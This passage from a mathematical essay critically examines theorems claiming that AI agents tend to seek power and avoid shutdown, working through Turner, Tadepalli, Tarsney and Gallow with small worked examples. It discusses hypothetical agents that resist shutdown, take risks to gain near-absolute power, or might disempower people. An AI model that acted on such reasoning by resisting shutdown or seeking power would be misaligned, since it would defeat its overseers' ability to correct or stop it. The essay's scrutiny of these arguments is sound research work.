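- If the agent can get from s to the states beyond a and b only by taking one of these actions in s (or an action with the same effect), then a is at least as likely to be optimal as b for most distributions.

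If a also offers an option outside the copy that is strictly best for some reward function, then the reverse statements are false for γ strictly between 0 and 1.

The example does not satisfy the main condition. With γ = 0.9, shutting down puts 9 units of time on Off, while going to A puts 0.9 on the hall and 8.1 on A, and relabelling the states cannot turn one set of amounts into the other. That is why a low discount rate could reverse the majority in the earlier version of this example. If the agent had to pass through a corridor to reach Off, we could swap the corridor with the hall and Off with A. The options after continuing would then contain a copy of the options after shutting down, and the proposition would apply for every γ. Turner and colleagues concede that such symmetries are hard to satisfy.

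Theorem 6.13 avoids the problem by considering only average reward over the long run. Instead of visit distributions, it uses the fraction of time that a policy eventually spends in each state. Call this the policy's long-run distribution. Let X and Y be two sets of long-run distributions that the agent can achieve from s, and suppose that

- X contains a copy of Y, and
- every other long-run distribution that is strictly best for some reward function involves none of the states that occur in X or Y.

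Then, for most distributions over reward functions, X is at least as likely as Y to contain an optimal long-run distribution. If X also has a member outside the copy that is strictly best for some reward function, the same statement with X and Y swapped is false.

In the example, X consists of staying in A and staying in B, and Y consists of staying in Off. These are the only long-run distributions. Swapping Off and A turns Y into staying in A, which is the copy of Y in X. Staying in B lies outside that copy, so the reverse is false, as the four-to-two vote confirms.

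The theorem may not apply even when X has more members than Y. Suppose the agent cannot settle in a room, and continuing offers two routines instead. One spends 70% of the time in A and 30% in B, and the other does the opposite. With the rewards 10, 9 and 0, shutting down is optimal if Off has the 10, and also if Off has the 9, because the better routine then averages only 7. Shutting down is therefore optimal in four of the six ways to assign the rewards, although continuing offers twice as many options. The theorem does not apply here because no involution turns "always in Off" into "70% in A and 30% in B". Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness in an environment can make their condition hard to meet.

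### From the theorem to shutdown

The claim about avoiding shutdown rests on Corollary 6.14. If the agent can reach at least two end states, then for any one of them, under most distributions over reward functions, ending up elsewhere is at least as likely to maximize average reward as ending up there. If the agent can reach a third end state, it is false that ending up in the chosen state is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up elsewhere under most distributions.

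The corollary applies to every end state, not just Off. In the example, four of the six reward functions make it optimal to avoid Off, four make it optimal to avoid A, and four make it optimal to avoid B. Yet no reward function makes it optimal to avoid all three, since one of the three end states must have the highest reward. The conjunction of countably many generic properties is generic, and the same is true of prevalent properties, but even three properties that each hold for most of an orbit may never hold together. Turner and colleagues similarly warn that if most distributions give one state more POWER than a second, and most give the second more than a third, it does not follow that most distributions rank the three states in that order.

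Shutdown differs from many other end states because the agent cannot leave it. A robot could idle forever in the middle of a room, so that spot is an end state. The corollary implies that most reward functions give the robot no reason to stay there, but it may still cross the spot on its way elsewhere. If the robot can never leave a state, however, a policy that ends up elsewhere must avoid that state altogether. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man. In one position, going left kills the player, while going in other directions can lead to thousands of other long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal not to go left, even though few of them resemble the game's usual score.

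There can also be an orbit majority in favour of POWER without one in favour of the action that seeks it. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where, if rewards are independent and uniform, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. The first state gives access to every useful outcome the second does, plus one more. But going there is a detour for most reward functions, and the first action is optimal with probability only 1/3.

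### A designer who wants the agent to shut down

Suppose a designer wants the agent to shut down but sometimes makes mistakes. She puts the top reward, 3, on Off with probability 0.99, on A with probability 0.005, and on B with probability 0.005. She then tosses a coin to decide which of the other two end states gets 2 and which gets 1.

This distribution does not change if we exchange A and B, so relabelling the end states produces just three distributions, one for each state that can take the place of Off.

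| State that gets the top reward with probability 0.99 | Probability of shutting down | Probability of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| A | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| B | 0.005 | 0.995 |

Two of the three distributions favour continuing, so the theorem holds. But the designer uses only the distribution in the first row, and her agent shuts down 99% of the time. The count would still be two to one if she made a mistake only once in a million attempts.

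The same is true of POWER. Under the designer's own distribution, the POWER of Off is its average reward, 2.985, and the POWER of the hall is the average of the better room's reward, 2.01. For this designer, then, shutting down is the POWER-seeking action. The hall has more POWER than Off under the other two distributions, which is enough for an orbit majority.

Turner and colleagues' earlier caveats about equal weights (the counting measure on each orbit) and designers' prior information show that they are aware of this. They reply that it may still be hard to find a member of the orbit that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but the theorems are not about how hard design is. In the example, the designer can easily find such a member because she knows which state is Off and only has to give it the highest reward.

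*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), a dissertation that includes these results, has a less cautious abstract. The abstract suggests that, because most goals conflict with ours, an agent "would very probably resist correction". To get from an orbit majority to "very probably", we would need to know how likely each member of the orbit is.

### Retargetable decision-makers

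The 2021 theorems apply only to agents that follow an optimal policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removes this restriction. It covers any procedure that takes a parameter and chooses outcomes with certain probabilities. The parameter can be a reward function but need not be.

Let S be a smaller set of outcomes, such as Off alone, and L a larger one, such as the two rooms. A parameter favours S if it makes a procedure more likely to choose an outcome in S than one in L. The procedure is retargetable from S to L if some permutation turns every parameter favouring S into one favouring L. For an agent that maximises reward, swapping Off and A is such a permutation. By the pairing argument, every retargetable procedure has an orbit majority for L. A procedure that shuts down for every parameter is not retargetable.

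Turner and colleagues had asked whether an environment with a million suitable involutions has stronger incentives than one with a single involution. To answer this, Turner and Tadepalli define an n-fold majority, in which the parameters favouring L are at least n times as numerous in every orbit as those favouring S. With n = 1, this is the earlier definition. They prove that an n-fold majority exists if, for each orbit, we can find n permutations such that

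- each of them turns every parameter in the orbit that favours S into one that favours L,
- the new parameters are among those we allow, and
- no two of the permutations ever produce the same new parameter, even from different starting points.

The proof is a counting argument. If m parameters in an orbit favour S, the n permutations turn them into nm different parameters that favour L. In the example, swapping Off with A turns the two reward functions that favour shutting down into (2, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 2), and swapping Off with B turns them into (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3). These four reward functions are all different, so those that favour L outnumber those that favour S two to one.

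The third condition is necessary. Turner and Tadepalli construct a procedure on the six permutations of 3, 2 and 1 in which two swaps each turn every parameter favouring S into one favouring L. The swaps produce overlapping sets of parameters, so three parameters favour L and three favour S.

The second condition matters if we want to exclude implausible parameters. Suppose we allow only reward functions that give Off the highest reward. Only (3, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 2) remain from the orbit, and both favour shutting down. Every swap that would change the decision produces a reward function we have excluded, so the theorem does not apply.

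For choices between outcomes, the majority grows with the number of options. If L contains n separate copies of S, and each involution maps the full set of available options to itself, an agent that maximises reward has an n-fold majority for L. At least n/(n + 1) of every orbit then favours L or is indifferent. With 500 rooms instead of two, this fraction is 500/501, or about 99.8%. But if the designer still puts the top reward on Off with probability 0.99, and divides the remaining 0.01 equally among the 500 rooms, her agent shuts down 99% of the time. Her distribution is the only one of the 501 in its orbit that favours shutting down.

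### Agents that do not maximise

Turner and Tadepalli prove the same n-fold majorities for several other ways of choosing. A satisficer picks at random among the options that are good enough. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward divided by a number called the temperature, so it makes more mistakes at higher temperatures. A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed as a safer alternative to a maximiser, picks at random from the best options, for example the top 10%. The same majorities hold for agents that draw a few options at random and take the best, and for agents that always choose the worst option.

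For the rewards 3, 2 and 1, we can count how many of the six reward functions make each kind of agent more likely to continue than to shut down.

| Way of choosing | More likely to continue | More likely to shut down | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Lowest reward | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Boltzmann, temperature 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Boltzmann, temperature 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Satisficer, any reward of at least 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
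| Random end state | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always Off | 0 | 6 | 0 |

All but the last satisfy the twofold inequality. For the satisficer, the majority is two to none, because Off and one of the rooms are both good enough in the other four cases. At temperature 3, the Boltzmann agent chooses so randomly that having two rooms makes it more likely to continue, even when Off has the highest reward.

More generally, Turner and Tadepalli prove the result for every procedure whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the options. Quantilisers need an extra assumption because they start from a base distribution, which gives the probability that the agent would choose each option if it ignored its goal. Turner and Tadepalli prove the result for a uniform base distribution and conjecture that it extends to any that makes each option in L at least as likely as each option in S. Neither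 the theorem nor the conjecture covers a quantiliser whose base distribution strongly favours Off.

These results make the theory much more general, but they also show that little of it concerns goals. An agent that chooses the worst outcome for its goal continues under the same majority of reward functions as one that chooses the best, and an agent that ignores its goal continues under a larger majority. These majorities arise because continuing leads to more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli connect this to power by observing that an agent can usually reach the larger set of outcomes only by staying alive or gaining control.

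It also matters that the agent chooses among outcomes and can bring about the one it chooses. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving. Someone who drives to a randomly chosen destination needs a working car for the whole journey, while someone who turns the steering wheel at random will not get far.

### Permuting actions instead of outcomes

Turner and Tadepalli's main illustration is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. At the start, the player has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose an agent receives a reward for its first action and chooses the action with the highest reward. If that action is down, swapping its reward with that of any of the other four makes the agent choose that one instead. Across all permutations of the rewards, the agent therefore chooses another action four times as often as it chooses down.

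Now suppose that the agent dies unless it goes down. If we permute the rewards of actions, the four-to-one majority favours dying, whereas if we permute the rewards of the outcomes that the agent can eventually reach, the majority favours survival, and therefore going down. Both counts are correct, and the environment is the same. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over actions as less worrying than retargetability over outcomes, and less useful in practice, because people generally want to direct an agent towards results.

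The outcome is what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the agent leaves the first room, because it can then visit other rooms and collect more items. If the agent chooses a policy that maximises the reward of the final screen, the majority for leaving is at least n to 1, where n is the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that do not, rounded down.

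A training process can also be retargetable, with the reward function as the parameter and the trained agent's behaviour as the output. Turner and Tadepalli analyse a simple learner that chooses among the five actions 100 times. On each trial it tries a different action with probability ε, and otherwise repeats the one that has worked best so far. The chance that it never tries the best action is at most (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰, or about 8% if ε is 0.1. This learner also has a four-to-one majority against any given action, although it sometimes fails to find the best one.

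More difficult tasks require better exploration. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, Turner and Tadepalli consider reward functions that assign a fixed value to each kind of item. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, does not learn to leave the first room under any of them, so permuting the values cannot retarget it to the other rooms. Go-Explore, a later algorithm designed to explore thoroughly, can get through the level, so Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be highly retargetable. They speculate that training methods generally become more retargetable as they improve, and that sufficiently advanced ones will produce agents that seek power in the real world for most settings of the reward function. "Most" is again counted within each orbit, and the conclusion also depends on the assumption that different reward functions would give the trained agent correspondingly different goals.

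## Almost all goals or only a majority

An orbit majority is a count within a finite list of reward functions, whereas the Kupka–Smale theorem allows only negligible exceptions. Geometry can show when a claim about reward functions could also hold with only negligible exceptions. In a finite environment, the difference between residual and prevalent sets does not matter.

### Open cones of reward functions

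Suppose an agent must choose between two actions, a and b. The value of a visit distribution f under a reward function R is f·R, which is linear in R. An action's value is that of the best visit distribution it leads to. Only finitely many distributions need comparing, so this value is a maximum of finitely many linear functions, which is continuous in R. If a is strictly better than b under R, it is therefore also strictly better under every reward function close enough to R. Multiplying R by a positive number doesn't change which action is better. So the reward functions that make a strictly better form an open cone, which is an open set that contains every positive multiple of each of its points. Those that make b strictly better form another.

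If both cones are nonempty, each contains a ball. A ball has positive volume and, by Baire's theorem, isn't meagre, so neither cone is negligible in either sense. Since the cones are disjoint, neither is residual or prevalent.

One reward function on each side is enough for this argument, and the two-room environment has several. So "most reward functions favour continuing" can't mean that the exceptions are negligible. In general, some reward function makes b strictly better than a exactly when b leads to a visit distribution that the agent could not match by taking a and then choosing at random among the available plans.

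Two distinct visit distributions f and g tie in value only if the reward function R satisfies (f − g)·R = 0. The reward functions that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane, which is closed, contains no ball and has volume zero, so it is negligible both topologically and in measure. A finite environment has finitely many such hyperplanes, so their union is also negligible. Turner and colleagues use this fact to show that a reward function drawn from any distribution with a density has, with probability 1, only one optimal visit distribution. Two actions can tie over a whole region of reward functions only if they lead to the same optimal visit distribution.

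The space of reward functions therefore consists of finitely many open cones and the thin boundaries between them. A union of these cones is negligible in both senses if it is empty and in neither sense otherwise, so it cannot be negligible in only one sense, as the set of Liouville numbers is.

Which goals form a majority depends on how much weight each cone gets, and neither notion specifies the weights. Suppose the agent in the example maximises average reward, and we draw the rewards of the three end states independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each end state is then best with probability 1/3. If we raise only the mean for Off to 3, Off is best with a probability of about 97%. The same sets have probability zero under both distributions, but Off is best for a minority of reward functions under the first and a majority under the second.

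### From an orbit majority to a probability

An orbit majority becomes a statement about probability if the distribution over reward functions is permutation-symmetric, meaning that relabelling the states doesn't change it. Turner and colleagues give a very short proof. The orbit of a symmetric distribution contains only the distribution itself, so an option with an orbit majority must be at least as likely to be optimal as its rival under that distribution.

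Drawing each state's reward independently from the same distribution gives a symmetric distribution, but the rewards don't have to be independent. Shuffling a fixed list of rewards also gives one, as does drawing a shared base level for all states and then adding independent noise to each.

We can also split the draw into two stages, first picking an orbit and then a member of it. Symmetry makes the members of each orbit equally likely, so the proportion of votes in an orbit is a conditional probability. Averaging over orbits preserves the inequality. In the two-room example, an agent that maximises average reward continues with probability exactly 2/3 under every symmetric distribution that gives ties probability zero.

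Without symmetry, the members of an orbit are not equally likely. The designer in the previous section gave Off the top reward with probability 0.99, and each room with probability 0.005. If someone shuffled the labels at random before she switched on her agent, it would shut down with probability (0.99 + 0.005 + 0.005)/3, or 1/3. The orbit count correctly describes this shuffled agent, but shuffling discards the designer's most important information, namely which state was Off.

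A distribution that is only roughly symmetric still limits the odds of shutting down. Suppose that exchanging the rewards of Off and either room never makes a reward function more than k times less likely. Each reward function that favours shutting down has two partners that favour continuing, one for each room, and each partner is at least 1/k times as likely. The odds of shutting down are therefore at most k to 2. For the designer, k is 0.99/0.005 = 198, so the bound is 99 to 1, which equals her actual odds. For the bound to imply that an agent will probably continue, k must be below 2.

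### Infinitely many states

The power-seeking theorems assume finitely many states. The counting breaks down without this assumption, but the argument about open cones still works. If rewards are bounded and we change each of them by at most ε, the discounted value of every policy changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), so strict preferences still survive small changes.

Suppose the end states are Off and infinitely many rooms, numbered 1, 2, 3, …, and their rewards are 1, 1/2, 1/3, … in some order. Infinitely many orders give the reward of 1 to Off, infinitely many give it to a room, and these two sets of orders are the same size. If we apply the definition of an orbit majority literally, this orbit satisfies the inequality in both directions.

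We can't use proportions instead, because there is no uniform distribution over infinitely many rooms. If each room has probability 0, the total is 0, and if each has the same positive probability, the total is infinite. Taking a limit over ever larger finite sets doesn't help much, since the answer can depend on the order in which we add the states. If shutting down and continuing each lead to infinitely many end states, adding them alternately gives a proportion of one half, while adding nine of one kind for each of the other gives nine tenths.

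Symmetric distributions still exist, since we can draw each reward independently from the same distribution. But under a symmetric distribution, every end state has the same probability of being the only best one. Since these events exclude each other and there are infinitely many of them, each has probability 0. The same reasoning applies to pairs of tied winners, triples, and so on. So with probability 1, either infinitely many end states tie for best or there is no best one. For example, if the rewards are independent and uniform on [0, 1], some states come as close to 1 as we like but none reaches it, so the agent has no optimal policy.

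If the states form a continuum, such as positions in a room, we have to choose a measure on them before we can say which relabellings are fair. The space of reward functions has no Lebesgue measure that we could use instead.

### Random agents

Tarsney keeps the number of outcomes finite but drops the discounted rewards. The setting is a decision tree in which the agent makes choices, chance events occur, and every path ends in one of at least three outcomes. A strategy produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. With three outcomes, the possible lotteries form a triangle whose corners are the outcomes. The lotteries available on one branch of the tree form a region of this triangle, which is convex because the agent may randomise. An agent that maximises expected utility judges each branch by the best lottery in its region.

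To express ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney calls a utility function randomly generated if we draw it from a distribution with three properties:

- it is permutation-symmetric;
- it is regular, meaning that every set of utility functions with positive volume has positive probability;
- it gives probability 0 to uniform utility functions, which assign every outcome the same utility.

The last condition excludes agents that effectively have no goals. Tarsney deliberately does not assume that the utilities are independent or follow any particular distribution.

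Suppose we rank branches by some measure of power, and agents that are indifferent between two branches toss a coin. The ranking is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher branch as the lower one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher branch, and absolutely convergent if it chooses the higher branch with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every distribution with the three properties.

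Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries. He gives four definitions of "wider" and proves a proposition about each.

| Proposition | Power relation | Lotteries on the more powerful branch | Strongest grade of convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inclusion | include all those on the other branch, and more | strict |
| 2 | Interiority | contain all those on the other branch in their interior | absolute |
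| 3 | Permuted inclusion | include a relabelled copy of the others, and more | weak |
| 4 | Permuted interiority | contain a relabelled copy of the others in their interior | strict |

When one branch's options include all of the other's, the larger branch is never worse and is sometimes better. The smaller branch's set of lotteries is convex, so for any lottery outside it, some utility function ranks that lottery above everything inside. All nearby utility functions do the same, and by regularity they have positive probability. But ties can be common. If one branch leads only to Off and the other offers a choice between Off and A, an agent that prefers Off is indifferent between the branches. If Off and A never have equal utility, a random agent chooses the larger branch with probability 3/4.

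Interiority rules out such ties. Suppose one branch gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3. The other lets the agent choose one outcome to have a probability of 0.4, leaving 0.3 for each of the others. By randomising its choice, the agent can reach every lottery in a small triangle around the equal one. Unless all three outcomes have the same utility, shifting some probability from a worse outcome to a better one raises expected utility, so the second branch is strictly better.

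Proposition 2 is therefore a true almost-all result. Its only exceptions are the uniform utility functions, which form a single line in a space of three or more dimensions, so they are negligible in both senses. The proof doesn't use symmetry or regularity, and the conclusion holds for any distribution that gives uniform utility functions probability 0, including one a designer has chosen carefully. The result doesn't extend to the other three relations, because each allows an open cone of utility functions for which the more powerful branch is not strictly better.

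An agent may also take risks to reach a more powerful branch. If it values only the first outcome, the branch with a favourite is worth 0.4 to it and the other branch 1/3, so it would accept up to a one-in-six chance of a worthless outcome to reach the better branch. If it values two outcomes equally and the third at nothing, the branches are worth 0.7 and 2/3, and it would accept a risk of just under 5%.

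Interiority is a demanding condition, however. If shutting down leads to the outcome Off for certain, its lottery is a corner of the triangle, which can't be in the interior of any set of lotteries. Tarsney instead treats death as leaving a single lottery over what happens next, which a surviving agent could roughly reproduce by doing nothing. On this view, survival is superior by inclusion and typically by interiority. The argument works only if the outcomes don't specify whether the agent survived.

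Information fits the same pattern, because an agent can always ignore what it learns, so free information never removes any of the lotteries available to it. Money and computing power might expand the region in every direction. Tarsney admits that these are idealisations and that almost every real choice rules something out.

### Relabelling outcomes

Permuted inclusion is the relation closest to the theorems about orbits, and it gives only a weak guarantee. In Tarsney's example, an agent can go up or down, and the outcomes are x, y and z. Going up gives them probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Exchanging x and y turns the lottery for going up into the first of the two for going down, so going down counts as more powerful. Yet agents that prefer x to y go up and agents that prefer y to x go down, and by symmetry the two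 kinds are equally likely. The extra lottery doesn't change this, because it appeals only to agents that would have gone down anyway.

With permuted interiority, a random agent is strictly more likely to choose the more powerful branch, but the difference can be tiny. Suppose one branch gives x a probability of 80%, and y and z 10% each. The other, more powerful branch gives y 80%, and x and z 10% each, but also lets the agent move one percentage point of probability between any two outcomes. An agent that cares only about x still takes the first branch, so the convergence is not absolute. (Tarsney's example for this point is a choice between two certain outcomes out of four, but the lotteries it offers form a line segment, which has no interior among lotteries over four outcomes.) If the utilities are independent and uniform on [0, 1], a random agent takes the more powerful branch about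 50.5% of the time.

All four relations leave many pairs of branches unranked. Proposition 5 implies that this is unavoidable, because no ranking of all possible branches can be convergent. The proof uses two branches. On the first, the agent can rule out one outcome and leave the others equally likely. With three outcomes, for example, the remaining two each have probability 1/2. On the second, the agent can raise the probability of one outcome above the rest, such as to 3/5, with 1/5 for each of the other two.

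| Utilities of the outcomes | Rule out the worst | Raise the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 (easily pleased) | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1, 0, 0 (hard to please) | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An easily pleased agent mainly wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while a hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Ruling out the worst outcome is better exactly when the middle outcome's utility is more than a third of the way from the worst to the best.

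Both branches treat the three outcomes alike, so shuffling the utilities doesn't change which branch an agent prefers. All agents in an orbit therefore prefer the same branch, but which branch that is depends on the orbit. A distribution that puts 99% of its weight on shuffles of 1, 1, 0 and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all utility functions meets all three of Tarsney's conditions, and at least 99% of its agents rule out the worst. If the 99% is on shuffles of 1, 0, 0 instead, at least 99% raise the best. With independent, uniform utilities, two thirds rule out the worst.

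A numerical measure of power doesn't avoid this problem. Tarsney considers a measure that takes, for each set of outcomes, the highest probability with which an agent can bring about an outcome in that set, and then averages over all sets. For our two branches, the average is about 0.69 for ruling out and 0.65 for raising. Ruling out therefore scores higher, although hard-to-please agents nearly always choose raising.

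The environment with the 70–30 routines in the previous section has a similar problem. Shutting down won four to two when the rewards were 10, 9 and 0, but it loses four to two when they are 10, 1 and 0.

### Near-absolute power

Tarsney argues that these gaps matter less for agents that have a chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. A branch that gives absolute power makes every lottery in the triangle available, so no other branch can be better under any utility function. Expected utility also changes continuously with the available lotteries, so near-absolute power is nearly as attractive.

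Suppose an agent can accept equal chances of three outcomes or bid for absolute power, and a failed bid leads to its worst outcome. The hard-to-please agent values the equal chances at 1/3 and a successful bid at 1, so it bids if the probability of failure is below 2/3. The easily pleased agent values the equal chances at 2/3, so it bids only if that probability is below 1/3. If it could instead rule out the worst outcome without giving anything up, it would have no reason to take a risk. Tarsney therefore excludes cases where an agent's other prospects are already very good or where gaining power would require great sacrifices. He expects the results to be much less informative in a world of many competing agents, where nobody can come close to absolute power.

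An agent can gain power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that each could get any topping by suggesting it. Each therefore has absolute power over the order. He thinks agents must compete for power, at least partly, when they want different things and won't give way, but he leaves open the question of when they would seek to disempower others.

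Tarsney also leaves open what happens if an agent dislikes power-seeking in itself. Such an aversion would rule out absolute convergence. But under complete ignorance, an attraction to power seems just as likely as an aversion, so he suspects that the weaker grades of convergence could still hold.

### Three biases in random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow focuses on an agent's attitude to how an outcome comes about. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a number to each of finitely many worlds, or complete ways that things could turn out. He draws these numbers at random and independently, each from a distribution symmetric about the same mean μ.

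This symmetry is a reflection, not a permutation, and replaces each desire D with 2μ − D. That reverses every preference between two fixed acts and leaves the distribution unchanged. So for any two acts whose expected consequences differ, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. Gallow proves this as Proposition 3. The argument doesn't extend to branches with later choices, because the value of such a branch is the maximum over several plans, and reflection turns a maximum into a minimum.

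Gallow mostly studies what he calls grand-world decisions, where a world includes the choice that the agent, Sia, made. If Sia wants to calculate digits of π, she might also prefer not to spend time turning humanity into spare atoms, and Gallow thinks we shouldn't assume such a preference away. In a grand-world decision, each available act is best for a set of desires that contains an open cone, so no act is best for almost all desires.

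This also limits Tarsney's results. In a grand world, different branches never lead to the same outcome, so the lotteries on one branch never include those on another. No branch's region has an interior either, because its lotteries all give probability 0 to the outcomes on other branches. Of the four power relations, only permuted inclusion can hold, and it gives the weakest guarantee. An almost-all result such as Proposition 2 is possible only if agents don't care how they reach an outcome.

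Gallow still finds three biases, by which he means that some choices have a better chance than they would if Sia picked at random.

Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance. To show this, Gallow assumes that Sia's desires for all worlds follow the same bell curve. An act's expected utility averages her desires over the worlds it might lead to, and averages vary less than single draws, so an act with a certain result is more likely to be exceptionally good or exceptionally bad. Suppose one act has a certain result and two others each have an equal chance of leading to either of two worlds, and no two acts share a world. Sia chooses the act with the certain result about 37% of the time and each of the others about 32% of the time. The bias disappears when she has only two acts to choose from.

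She also tends to keep her desires. In Gallow's example, she can keep them and later choose between a and b, or change them and be certain to choose a. Keeping them lets her get the better of two worlds, while changing them leads to a third world. She keeps them more than half the time, or two thirds of the time if her desires for all three worlds have the same distribution.

Finally, she tends to make choices that leave her more choices later. Suppose there are ten prizes, and each day she can take that day's prize or wait for the next. The first prize is her favourite only one time in ten, so she usually waits. Gallow finds this bias both in agents that pick a complete plan and stick to it and in agents that make a new decision at each step while predicting their later ones.

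### How much the biases support

Gallow concludes that these biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's view that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of superintelligence. He points out that people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but neither answer is likely. He adds that it is unclear whether the biases make catastrophe more or less likely. A plan to eliminate humanity might depend on how people respond, which leaves a lot to chance, and a world without other agents might require fewer decisions.

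A preference for having later choices does not always favour survival either. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and if she survives she faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many begin with roulette, so if she chooses a complete plan at the start, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

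Thorstad cites Gallow's doubts about whether disempowering people would preserve an agent's options. He adds that an agent might value its options, as people do, without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe.

None of Gallow's models contains an action like building technology or acquiring resources, which weakens his case. Instrumental convergence is a claim about such first steps, and comparing complete plans can hide their advantage. Suppose Sia can bring about any of 10 worlds with her bare hands, or first build a tool and then bring about any of 100 others, and her desires for all 110 follow the same bell curve. For any two of the 110 plans, she is equally likely to prefer either one, as Proposition 3 requires. Yet the probability that her favourite plan involves the tool is 100/110, or about 91%.

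Gallow's third bias covers this example, since the tool gives Sia more to choose from later. But he also suspects that enhancing her abilities would make the future less predictable, in which case the first bias favors not building it. Suppose each of the 100 plans with the tool has ten equally likely results, all different. If her desires have a standard deviation of 1, each plan's expected utility has a standard deviation of only about 0.32. The best of these plans is on average about 0.8 above the mean, compared with about 1.5 for the best of the ten plans without the tool. Sia now builds the tool only about 10% of the time. This assumes that her desires for the ten possible results are independent. If she values similar worlds alike, the uncertainty lowers the expected utility of her best plan with the tool by much less.

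## How the choice of states and environments changes the count

Every count in the last two sections started from a list of outcomes, such as Off, room A and room B. The theorems apply to any such list, but they include no rule for choosing one. A robot can switch itself off standing up or lying down, in the kitchen or in the garage, and we could treat each of these as a separate end state.

### Splitting the shutdown state

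Suppose we split Off into k end states and let the agent choose among them. The agent still maximises average reward, and we still draw each end state's reward independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the k + 2 end states is equally likely to be the best, so continuing is optimal with probability 2/(k + 2). This is 2/3 for k = 1, 1/2 for k = 2 and 1/5 for k = 8.

The orbits change in the same way. With k = 8 and ten different rewards, a room has the highest reward in exactly a fifth of each orbit. The eight shutdown states contain four separate copies of the two rooms, so Turner and Tadepalli's theorem now gives a fourfold majority for shutting down. It previously gave a twofold majority for continuing, with the same robot and surroundings.

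A finer description does not always favour shutdown. If we split each room into eight end states too, 16 of the 24 end states involve continuing, and the probability is 2/3 again. The probability also depends on whether the agent or chance picks among the new states. The table shows the probability that continuing is optimal if rewards are uniform on [0, 1]. In the last column, switching off is equally likely to lead to each of the k shutdown states.

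| Shutdown states | The agent chooses among them | Chance chooses among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 50% | 71% |
| 8 | 20% | 74% |

If chance determines which of the k Off states the agent ends up in, shutting down is worth the average of their rewards, and Gallow's bias against leaving things to chance applies. Splitting Off by details that the agent can't control, such as where dust settles on it, therefore makes shutdown slightly less attractive.

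In the Pac-Man example of Turner and colleagues, the "game over" state shows the final configuration of the board, so different deaths can lead to different end states. Going left causes immediate death and leads to only one of these states, while the thousands of outcomes in other directions can include later deaths. The count therefore shows only that avoiding immediate death is optimal for most reward functions, since the best outcome may still be a later death.

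### The principle of indifference

According to the principle of indifference, we should give possibilities equal probability if we have no reason to think one more likely than another. Tarsney relies on a similar idea when he uses permutation-symmetric distributions to express ignorance about an agent's goals.

But we can't determine what counts as one outcome from ignorance alone. If rewards are distributed symmetrically over the outcomes and ties have probability zero, continuing is optimal with probability 2/3 when the outcomes are Off, A and B, and 1/2 when Off is split into two outcomes. Describing the environment with only one kind of Off amounts to assuming that the agent's goals never depend on how it is switched off.

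In 1889, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a famous example of this kind of problem. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. If we pick the chord's two endpoints uniformly on the circle, the answer is 1/3. If we pick a direction and then the chord's distance from the centre uniformly, it is 1/2, and if we pick the chord's midpoint uniformly inside the circle, it is 1/4. The answers differ because each method is uniform in a different quantity. Prevalence has a similar weakness, because a change of coordinates changes which perturbations count as additive.

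The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1973 that Bertrand's problem does have a single answer. The problem doesn't specify the circle's size or position, so the answer should stay the same if we enlarge the circle slightly or move it. Only the method that gives 1/2 meets this requirement. Jaynes also threw straws onto a circle, and the results agreed with this answer.

Taking the list of states from physics, as a defender of the power-seeking theorems might likewise hope to do, deals with only some kinds of splitting. Chance selects among a switched-off robot's countless microscopic states, so they don't produce a majority for shutdown. But the agent's choices about when and where to switch off are also physically real. Suppose an agent can put a house into any of 1,000 arrangements and then either keep running or switch off. There are 2,000 possible results, and the agent is off in half of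 them. With independent rewards, it eventually switches off with probability 1/2, but the probability that it does so immediately, leaving the house as it was, is only 1/2,000. A finer physical description can therefore remove the majority against shutdown while preserving a majority for postponing it.

Jaynes also relied on real symmetries of the problem, since moving a circle by an inch makes no difference to how straws land on it. The permutations in the power-seeking theorems can swap very different states, such as a robot that is switched off and one that is running in room A, so they reflect at most a symmetry in our ignorance.

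Tarsney's inclusion relation needs no permutations, because it holds whenever one branch offers every lottery that the other does. An inclusion that holds under a fine description of outcomes still holds after we merge some of them, but splitting outcomes can destroy it. For example, the outcome in which an agent survives and does nothing might match the outcome in which it dies in every respect we list, until we list another. Tarsney accepts a similar point about absolute power, which is arguably impossible if we distinguish outcomes finely enough.

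### Dreamland

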